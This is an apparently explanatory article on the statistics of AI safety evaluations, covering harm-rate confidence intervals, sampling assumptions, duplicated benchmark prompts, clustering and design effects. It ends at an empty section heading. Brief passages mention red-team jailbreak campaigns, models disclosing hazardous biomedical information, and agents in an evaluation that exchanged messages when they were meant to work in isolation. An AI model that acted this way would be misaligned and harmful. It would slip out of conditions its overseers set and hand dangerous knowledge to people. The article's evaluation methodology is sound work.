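# Statistical uncertainty in AI safety evaluations when sampling assumptions fail

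## What a harm rate estimates and what its error bar assumes

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator tests an AI system on a set of cases, judges whether each outcome was harmful, and counts the harmful ones. The cases may be single prompts, such as a request for help with a weapon, or long sessions of work on a task. Anthropic, for example, ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user. Developers publish percentages from tests like this when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them.

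The 4,100 sessions matter mainly for what they suggest about the sessions real users will have, so the percentage is a statistical estimate. Researchers usually report the error in an estimate with an error bar, a range around the estimate that should contain the true value most of the time. Whether it does depends on how the test cases were selected.

### From a count to a rate

A harm rate is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population ends in a harmful outcome under a stated scoring rule. Evaluators choose each part of this definition. The target population is the set of situations the safety claim is about, along with how often each occurs, such as all requests that users send in a month or all requests from people who want to do damage. The scoring rule defines what counts as harmful, and a judge (a person, a program or another AI model) applies it.

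A trial is the unit that the evaluator counts once, and it is easy to misidentify. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes an expert who attacks a model with a hundred probes, adapting each one to the model's previous answer. The whole campaign is one trial, so counting each probe separately would inflate the sample size a hundredfold.

Much published work skips these choices. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) look at attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack procedure obtains a response scored as harmful. They separate the quantity of interest from the instrument that measures it. The quantity depends on a distribution over harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works, and an ideal success criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks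 a policy. The instrument is a particular list of prompts and a particular judge. Studies tend to specify the instrument in detail and leave the quantity vague, so it is hard to say what the resulting percentage estimates.

### The standard error and two intervals

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ trials and counts $k$ harmful outcomes. The observed rate $\hat p = k/n$ estimates the true rate $p$. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise with fresh trials, $k$ would come out somewhat different each time. The standard error measures that spread, and for independent trials with a common probability of harm it equals

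$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Since $p$ is unknown, the standard error is calculated with $\hat p$ in its place. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. This gives the normal interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends this method for AI evaluations in general. With 20 harmful outcomes in 100 trials, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from 12.2% to 27.8%.

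The "95%" describes the method. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals it produces should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage.

If 100 trials produce no harmful outcomes, the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{0 \times 1/100} = 0$ and the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the trials had ruled out harm. A system with a true harm rate of 1% gives this result 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Across all possible counts, the normal interval for such a system contains the true rate about 63% of the time. This coverage is also about 63% with 1,000 trials and a true rate of 0.1%, because it depends here on the expected number of harms, $np$, which is 1 in both cases. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed trials, fails in the same way because resampling a hundred zeros gives only zeros.

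In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials from each. At 100 trials, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all possible rates, most of which are far from zero. Coverage is much worse when the true rate is a few percent or less, as it mostly is in safety evaluations of well-trained models.

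The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, replaces the normal approximation with the binomial distribution itself, which gives the probability of each count $k$ in $n$ independent trials. The upper limit is the harm rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a probability of 2.5%. For $k = 0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, which is 3.6% for 100 trials.

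Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from the candidate rate $p$ instead of the observed $\hat p$, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The first three methods compare as follows for small counts in 100 trials.

| Harmful outcomes in 100 trials | Normal interval | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
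|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 1.6% to 11.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 12.7% to 29.2% | 13.3% to 28.9% |

Replacing the normal interval matters more than choosing between the exact and Wilson intervals, but there is a case for the exact interval in safety work. At a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, the Wilson interval has 92% coverage and the exact interval has 98%. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95% when the binomial model holds. It is wider, but an evaluator who would rather overstate a risk than understate it can accept that.

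### Three assumptions inside the binomial model

"Exact" refers to the arithmetic only. Every interval in the table rests on the same model, which joins three assumptions that can fail separately:

1. The trials are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the result of another once the population is known.
2. The trials all come from one distribution.
3. That distribution is the target population.

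Trials that are independent and share a common distribution are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Independence fails when trials share a source. For example, running ten prompts ten times each on a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt produces ten independent trials, not a hundred. Prompts written from a shared template are also dependent, though less so. Ignoring this dependence usually makes the interval too narrow.

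Trials can share a common distribution even when some prompts are more dangerous than others. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from one pool, every trial has the same overall chance of harm before the draw. The assumption fails when the procedure changes during the evaluation, for example if the first fifty prompts come from a public collection and the next fifty from a file of requests that broke an earlier model, or if the developer patches the system halfway through. The combined harm rate then depends on how many trials the evaluator happened to run under each condition.

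That the test prompts match the target population is a different kind of assumption, because the test results cannot confirm it. The prompts may be a perfect random sample from a pool that barely resembles deployment prompts. Kaur states formally that finding no harm in a sample from a test distribution sets no upper bound on harm in deployment without a further assumption linking that distribution to deployment.

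### Random error and bias

Random error comes from chance differences between samples, and it shrinks as the number of trials grows. An evaluator needs four times as many trials to halve the standard error. Bias is the gap between the procedure's average result and the true value, and running more trials of the same kind does not change it.

A hypothetical case shows how bias and standard error interact. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests in English and 10% of those in other languages, and that 40% of the risky requests in deployment are in other languages. The target harm rate is $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 5.2\%$, but the evaluator tests only in English. With 100 trials and 2 harmful outcomes, the exact interval is 0.2% to 7.0%, which contains the target rate. With 10,000 trials and 200 harmful outcomes, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and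 the target rate lies far outside it. Running 100 times as many trials reduces the combined error (the square root of squared bias plus squared standard error) only from 3.5 percentage points to 3.2.

So the larger test is slightly more accurate but much more misleading to a reader who thinks the error bar describes deployment. A judge that misses a constant share of harmful answers has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction in terms from measurement theory, calling sampling variation a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement a problem of validity. They consider validity the more serious problem in published attack success rates.

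### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

Even without bias, the same data can justify two different error bars, depending on which quantity is being estimated. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. It covers question-answering benchmarks and rates of correct answers, but the same algebra applies to rates of harm.

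The difference comes from what could have turned out otherwise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) accordingly treats each prompt $i$ as having its own probability $p_i$ of a given result, with the prompts themselves drawn from an unknown distribution. If an evaluator samples $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and averages, the variance of the estimated rate is

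$$\frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between prompts}}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,m}.$$

For a claim about the fixed benchmark, only the right-hand term counts. The test includes every prompt the claim covers, so the only uncertainty is in the responses. Both terms count for a claim about similar prompts in general, because the choice of prompts also adds uncertainty.

If 90 of 100 prompts never produce harm and the other 10 produce it half the time, the average harm rate is 5%. With one response per prompt, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the fixed set and 2.2 for the wider population of prompts. The ordinary formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives the second figure. With twenty responses per prompt, the standard error for the fixed set falls to 0.35 points, but the standard error for the wider population levels off at about 1.5. Extra responses give the evaluator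 more information about these 100 prompts but almost none about how the model would respond to others.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark that includes physics, chemistry and biology questions. The ordinary formula gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not over the wider population of questions. The publication also fits mixed models, which explicitly estimate the variation between and within questions and can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, but require further assumptions.

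Only the claim about a wider population needs an account of how the items were sampled. Anthropic's guidance treats a benchmark's questions as drawn from an imagined "question universe", and the between-prompt term in the formula is meaningful only if that is a fair description of how they were chosen. For most safety sets, a team instead wrote prompts or collected attacks that had worked before. The population of "similar" items is then whatever the same team would have put together on another day, and it need not resemble the requests that a deployed system receives. Evaluators still usually want to make the wider claim. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) notes that the aim of a language-model benchmark is to learn how a model should perform on similar tasks, while evaluators commonly report only the average over the items at hand.

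### Four of 328: the Claude 2 model card

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 with a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. According to Kaur, the card reports that the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the observed rate is 4/328, or 1.22%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The normal-approximation interval is lower at both ends, running from 0.03% to 2.41%.

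But the test sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four flagged cases are prompts, and the number of harmful responses is not reported. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts contain between 4 and 20 harmful responses, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.22%. Kaur also cites the card's report that about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case went wrong. If that means two or three of five, it narrows the total only slightly, to between 5 and 18. If prompts were flagged by another rule, such as an average score over the five responses, unflagged prompts may also contain harmful responses, and the observed rate could exceed 1.22%. An interval for the rate per response is even harder to calculate, because five responses to the same prompt are not independent trials.

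Kaur thinks a deployment claim needs the rate per response, since users receive responses. That seems right for a user who asks once. For an attacker who resends a request until something gets through, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five tries is more relevant. Either rate is legitimate to report, but comparing one developer's rate per prompt with another's rate per response would have no clear meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues offer the medical parallel of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

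The target population is no clearer than the trial. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), describes an internal evaluation on "a large representative set of harmful prompts", in which the new model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The announcement gives no counts and does not specify which population the set represents or whether this was the 328-prompt test. The ambiguity about the trial, at least, could easily have been resolved with a list of 328 whole numbers between 0 and 5, one for each prompt. That list is enough to calculate both rates and how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated.

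## How safety evaluation sets are built and where independence breaks

Prompts tend to succeed or fail together when one person wrote them in the same afternoon or a program filled them in from one template. Even a full list of harmful-response counts for the 328 Claude 2 prompts would not show which prompts are related in this way. An evaluator can learn that only from how the set was built.

Some steps in building an evaluation set make trials dependent, which can give the confidence interval the wrong width. Other steps make the mix of items differ from the target population, which can put the interval's centre in the wrong place, and some steps do both.

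### Where the items come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of current practice. The review started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six machine learning and language processing conferences, dated from 2018 to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

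Of the 445 papers, 43.3% used items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% used items generated by language models. These shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. The sampling method that comes closest to what the binomial intervals assume is random sampling, which the reviewers define as setting out a space of tasks and picking items from it by chance. It was used at least in part by 17.1% of the papers and was the only method in 7.0%. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning that they used whatever data set was at hand. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

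These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use fixed, predefined data. Most report a percentage without an uncertainty interval.

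### A few authors and many borrowings

People who write test prompts tend to return to the same subjects and ways of asking, so a hundred prompts from one author are less varied than one prompt from each of a hundred authors. *STAR* (2024), a study of human red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), collected 8,360 dialogues from 225 people, or about 37 each. To limit the effect of habit, the study used a program to generate each person's instructions with up to five randomly chosen parameters.

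The way crowdworkers are paid can make attacks in a dataset even less independent. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes crowdworkers who wrote one sentence with blanks and filled it in repeatedly to finish more tasks per hour. An evaluator who counts each row as a separate attack counts the same idea many times.

The interests of the people who build an evaluation set also determine its mix of subjects, which shifts the average result. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five open safety sets and found that one from GretelAI leans heavily towards privacy, while WildGuardMix emphasises self-harm. A model that handles self-harm well but privacy badly would look safer on WildGuardMix than on the GretelAI set.

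Reusing prompts carries these practices into later evaluation sets. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, have supplied seed data for later sets such as StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured duplication within AdvBench and HarmBench by scoring the similarity of every pair of prompts in each set. It counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt passed a chosen threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicated. At 0.85, about 89% were.

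Researchers have no agreed threshold for "too similar", and prompts that all ask for something harmful will resemble each other somewhat. Golchin and Wetter therefore ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Nearly 94% of the sample matched to AdvBench was unique at a threshold of 0.85, so AdvBench's figure is not just a product of the method. HarmBench has much less duplication than AdvBench, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at that threshold against 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. Results on AdvBench and on a set derived from it may also agree because the two sets share content, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

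How much duplicates matter depends on how they are grouped. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, draws 200 harm-related queries from four older sources. All the near-copies come from one source, LAB-Bench ProtocolQA, whose 66 queries fall into 28 groups, the largest with twelve members. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct queries, and *FUSE* concludes that an interval that treats all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

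That figure is right for an evaluator who scores one query per group. If all 200 queries stay in the average and near-copies always give the same result, the group of twelve counts twelve times as much as a single query. The set then gives about as much information as 82 independent queries, and the interval is too narrow by a factor of about 1.56. The true factor is probably between 1 and 1.56, since near-copies do not always give the same result.

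Removing duplicates can also shift the average score. To test methods of scoring harm, *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) pooled more than 22,000 harmful prompts from existing sets, then used a clustering algorithm to select a smaller, more varied subset. Selecting for variety gives rare kinds of request more weight than they had in the pool. This is an improvement if the pool's imbalance was accidental, but a distortion if common requests were common because people often make them. The average can also shift as a set ages. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that researchers keep reusing safety data long after the conditions under which it was validated have changed.

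### Items that a language model wrote

A language model can write thousands of prompts in an hour, but they all come from one system that tends to repeat certain phrasings. Some procedures also violate independence directly by making each new item depend on earlier ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes a generator that receives its own earlier items as a guide to difficulty, and notes that this may make later items more alike.

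Using several models to generate test prompts helps less than one might hope. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that different models answered so similarly that combining five of them would add much less diversity than their surface differences suggest. This evidence is only indirect, because the study examined survey answers rather than test prompts.

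Generated items can also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), human raters often judged model-written items more valid than human-written ones, but they were easier for models to solve. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.743 between models' accuracy on synthetic questions and on human-written ones in one comparison. With a different generator, the questions were so easy that every model scored near 100%, and the correlation dropped to 0.276.

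Neither paper tested harmful requests. If the same pattern holds for such requests, model-written attacks would be easier to recognise and refuse than human-written ones, and the measured harm rate would be too low.

### Templates, paraphrases and translations

Once a team has some items, it can easily generate more from them. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed include synthetic examples to increase their size. Kaur likewise observes that real benchmarks tend to grow from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

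*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), which tests whether models reveal hazardous biomedical knowledge, is a useful example because its structure is documented. It covers six risk domains with four scenarios each, or 24 in all. Each scenario appears in four "elicitation families", or broad ways of framing a request, and each framing has five variants, which gives 24 × 4 × 5 = 480 prompts.

Each scenario has 20 prompts that pursue the same aim in different words. If a model detects that a scenario is dangerous, it may well refuse all 20, and if it does not, it may answer many of them. Zhu and colleagues call such prompts "related realizations" of one scenario and do not treat them as independent. They calculate their intervals by resampling whole scenarios with all their prompts, so the uncertainty reflects 24 scenarios instead of 480 prompts. This is one way to correct the variance for clustering.

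The prompts are also related through their framings. Each of the 24 scenarios appears in the same four framings, so a weakness to one framing can raise the harm rate in every scenario. Resampling scenarios leaves the framings fixed, so the resulting interval applies to new scenarios presented in these four framings, but not to attacks that use a different one. Any claim about framings in general would be based on a sample of four.

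The equal split is sensible for comparing framings, but it affects the overall average. Each domain gets 80 prompts and each framing gets 120, whatever their shares among real requests. Averaged over the five systems tested, the disclosure rate ranged from 25.8% for the least effective framing to 43.2% for the most effective, and was 36.1% overall. Without the least effective framing, the overall average on the same scenarios would have been 39.5%.

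A long list of categories does not guarantee varied evidence either. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent signals a benchmark provides about the differences between models. Its estimate was about 1.5 for a test of function calling (operating software tools) with 20 listed categories, and 29 for a coding benchmark with a single label.

Paraphrases raise the prompt count in the same way as templates, and the usual checks for duplicates may not catch them. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) generated prompts in sets of three, with benign, malicious and ambiguous ("dual-use") versions of the same task. After removing prompts whose wording overlapped too much, it used a model to write four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. The paraphrases test whether a change of wording changes the tested model's behaviour, but they also reintroduce the kind of similarity that the filter was meant to limit.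 An average over all the prompts would also give dual-use prompts five-sevenths of the weight.

A hundred English prompts translated into ten languages make a thousand rows but only a hundred distinct requests, so the rows are not independent. The translations still add some information, because models can be safer in one language than in another. But a translated prompt may differ from what a native speaker with the same aim would type, so translation can also bias the estimate.

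### Whether shared origins show up in the results

Similar prompts make an interval too narrow only if models respond to them similarly. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. It covered four general benchmarks, none of them about safety, with between 8 and 14 models on each. For each benchmark, the researchers made a table of scores with one row per prompt and one column per model. Two rows are similar if the same models passed and failed both prompts.

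The researchers then shuffled the entries within each column many times. Shuffling keeps every model's average but destroys any pattern across the rows, so it shows how similar the rows would be by chance. On all four benchmarks, the row similarities in the real table differed significantly from those in the shuffled tables.

The test shows that the same prompts are hard for many models, which is only weak evidence against independence. Prompts drawn at random from one pool are i.i.d. even if some are harder than others, but most models will still fail the hard ones, and the test will come out positive.

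To look for causes, Ailem and colleagues checked whether prompts with similar meanings also had similar rows. They compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related content near each other. Only a news-summarising benchmark showed a significant link. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the text of the prompts explained nothing. But ANLI also includes human explanations of why a model got an item wrong, and prompts with similar explanations, such as the model failing to do the arithmetic, did have similar rows.

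A model can fail on two prompts about unrelated subjects because both depend on the same weak skill. Similarly, in a safety set, two requests about different harms could get past a model through the same gap in its training. A filter that removes similar text would keep both.

Ailem and colleagues also tested how weighting prompts unequally affects comparisons between models. They grouped prompts with similar rows and recalculated the scores, either keeping one representative per group or weighting prompts by their distance from that representative. Some models moved up to five places in the ranking. They then drew 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores shifted by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and on ANLI the top two models changed places in about half of the draws.

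The random weights provide little evidence of correlation, however. Statisticians use the same procedure, called the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate ordinary sampling error. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,200 independent prompts, the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would still be about ten points apart. The top two models on ANLI were probably just too close to separate. The five-place moves are better evidence because those weights are based on groups in the data, though some of the movement may be noise from cutting the benchmark down to a few representatives.

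*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measured clustering in the text of 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including safety sets. It used the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 scored above 0.6. Three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and four parts of Garak, a toolkit of automated attacks, scored between 0.73 and 0.88. Prompts on a common theme would rarely scatter evenly, so the HarmBench values are only mild evidence of clustering, while the Garak values are much stronger evidence.

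Llewellyn and colleagues then ran two small language models on the four Garak sets, 25 times per prompt. They fitted a statistical model that gives each group of prompts with similar text a single success rate. Its errors on held-out results were 4% to 73% smaller than those of models without such groups, which indicates that similar text went with similar results in these attack sets. Judging by the number of groups, the usual analysis overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. That range comes from narrow, repetitive attacks on two weak language models, so it may not apply to a varied set or a frontier system.

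### Repeated attempts and shared environments

Evaluators also add trials without adding prompts, by rerunning the same prompt or letting an attacker keep trying. In one experiment in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on whether models put higher-priority instructions first, 127 paid attackers refined their attacks over many attempts at the same task. Against GPT-5-Mini, they made about 8,900 attempts on 271 tasks, or about 33 per task, and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. The attempts at a task build on one another, so together they count as one trial. Even the 271 tasks are not fully independent, because some attackers worked on several.

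Repeated automatic runs can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer by a language model grader carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Models under test may vary more from run to run than graders do, so evaluators need to measure this variation for each system.

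In all these cases the trials share a source but do not affect each other. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can break independence more directly. If several agents use the same file store, account or server, one run can leave something behind that changes another run. Statisticians call this interference. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages when they were supposed to work in isolation.

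Grouping the runs by scenario does not solve this, because a shared channel can connect runs from every group. If all the runs can influence each other, a thousand runs amount to one observation of a single system of many agents. The harm rate may also depend on how many agents ran at once and in what order, in which case the runs do not share a common distribution. Giving each run a fresh, sealed environment prevents the problem. Where that is impossible, the evaluator can repeat the whole exercise in several separate environments and count each repetition as one trial.

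The table lists the main effect of each construction step on a harm rate and its interval.

| Construction step | Assumption it breaks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A few authors write the items | Independence; match with the target population | Wrong width and wrong centre |
| Reuse of older sets | Independence, if they contain near-copies; match with the target population | Wrong width and wrong centre |
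| Generation by a language model | Independence; match with the target population | Wrong width and wrong centre |
| Expansion from templates | Independence; match with the target population, if quotas set the mix | Wrong width, often wrong centre |
| Paraphrase and translation | Independence | Wrong width; wrong centre if some items get more versions than others or the wording is unnatural |
| Repeated sampling of the same prompts | Independence | Wrong width only, if every prompt gets the same number of runs |
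| Agent tasks that share an environment | Independence; common distribution | Wrong width and wrong centre |

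## Correlated prompts: clustered errors and effective sample size

When several prompts share a scenario or template, the ordinary standard error is usually too small. The size of the underestimate depends on how many prompts share each source and how strongly their results agree. Survey statisticians developed a correction decades ago for a similar problem, surveys that interview several people from the same neighbourhood, and it applies to safety evaluations with little change.

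### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has $n$ trials in independent clusters of size $m$. Each trial's score is 1 if the outcome was harmful and 0 if not, so its variance is $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the harm rate. Scores in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, so the covariance of any two is $\rho\sigma^2$. Scores in different clusters have zero covariance because the clusters are independent.

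The variance of the total number of harms is the sum of the $n$ variances plus the covariance of every pair of trials, counted in both orders. Each trial has $m-1$ partners in its own cluster, so $n(m-1)$ ordered pairs contribute. Dividing the total by $n$ to get a rate divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

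The first factor, $\sigma^2/n$, is the variance for independent trials. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Clustering has no effect when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho = 1$, every trial in a cluster has the same result, so the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

BioDisclose, for example, has 480 prompts in 24 scenarios of 20. If the harm rate is 20% and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 480 prompts give about as much precision as 72 independent ones. Accounting for the clustering raises the standard error from 1.8 to 4.7 percentage points and widens the normal 95% interval from 16.4%–23.6% to 10.7%–29.3%.

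A $\rho$ of 0.3 implies large differences between scenarios. Since $\rho$ is the share of variance that lies between clusters, the scenarios' harm rates have a variance of $0.3 \times 0.16$, or a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A model like this refuses almost everything in many scenarios and complies with at least half the prompts in a few.

Writing more prompts for the same scenarios adds little to the effective sample size, which is 72 with 20 prompts per scenario. It would be 65 with ten and would approach only $24/0.3 = 80$ as the number of prompts grew without limit. Spreading the same 480 prompts over 48 scenarios, with ten prompts each, would raise it to 130.

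Clusters often differ in size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, considers the average cluster size a reasonable substitute for $m$. This works if the sizes are similar, but large clusters contribute far more pairs than small ones, so the exact replacement for $m$ is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by $n$. For the 200 FUSE queries, the average is 1.23 and the exact value is 2.44, which explains the gap between the two correction factors given earlier.

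### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for $\rho$ and assumes that it is the same in every cluster. Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, need neither. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's guidance, brought them into language-model evaluation:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{ordinary}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{k\neq l} d_{ck}\,d_{cl}}$$

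$d_{ck}$ is the deviation of trial $k$ in cluster $c$, its score minus the average over all trials. The first term under the root is the square of the ordinary standard error. The double sum adds the products of the deviations for every pair of different trials in the same cluster, counting each pair twice. A product is positive when both trials lie on the same side of the average, so agreement within clusters increases the sum. The factor $1/n^2$ appears because the harm rate is an average rather than a total.

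An equivalent calculation is easier to follow by hand. The difference between the observed and expected number of harms is squared for each cluster, and the square root of the sum of these squares is divided by $n$. With an overall rate of 20%, a scenario of 20 prompts would be expected to have four harmful outcomes. If it has 12, it contributes $8^2 = 64$ to the sum. Twenty independent prompts would contribute 3.2 on average.

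The formula allows clusters of any size and correlations of any strength, as long as the clusters themselves are independent.

### How strong clustering is in practice

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM consists of the same school math problems translated into ten languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

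| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise average. If the clusters within each benchmark were equal in size, the ratios would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM. At MGSM's $\rho$, ten language versions of a prompt carry roughly as much information as 2.8 separate prompts.

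*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger correction for a test of whether models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment. The test has 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 expert-written rules. The clustering analysis covers 5,180 of these questions, or about 44 per rule. Across 30 models, the paper reports a $\rho$ of 0.87 to 0.91, a design effect of about 40, an effective sample size of about 130, and intervals about six times wider than the ordinary ones.

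These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they conflict with other results in the same paper. When De Silva and colleagues calculated intervals directly from the accuracy on each rule, the intervals were only 3.2 times wider, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10. Accuracy per rule had an average standard deviation of 0.222, against about 0.07 for independent questions, and squaring that ratio also gives about 10. For a model with 75% accuracy, a $\rho$ of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the model would answer the questions for nearly every rule either all correctly or all incorrectly. This happened in only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model.

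A design effect of 10 means a $\rho$ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The reported 0.9 looks like a different quantity, the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which is high even when single questions agree only weakly. The two are easy to confuse because both are ratios of between-cluster variance to a total. Evaluators can quickly catch the mistake by comparing the spread of cluster averages with the spread expected from independent trials.

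All four benchmarks measure capability, but BioDisclose provides usable evidence for a safety set. Zhu and colleagues report the share of 480 prompts that drew detailed hazardous information, with intervals from resampling the 24 scenarios. They do not report $\rho$, but it can be estimated from those intervals.

| System | Disclosure rate | 95% interval | Implied design effect | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
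|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 3.1% to 16.7% | 6.9 | 0.31 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21.5% | 13.8% to 29.6% | 4.6 | 0.19 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 24.8% to 49.0% | 7.9 | 0.36 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 43.3% to 54.6% | 1.6 | 0.03 | 301 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 54.6% to 73.1% | 4.6 | 0.19 | 103 |

So the assumed $\rho$ of 0.3 in the worked example is realistic for a set built this way. But $\rho$ varies more than tenfold between systems on identical prompts, so an evaluator cannot safely reuse a value from an earlier model. Each value is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 scenarios.

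### Choosing what counts as a cluster

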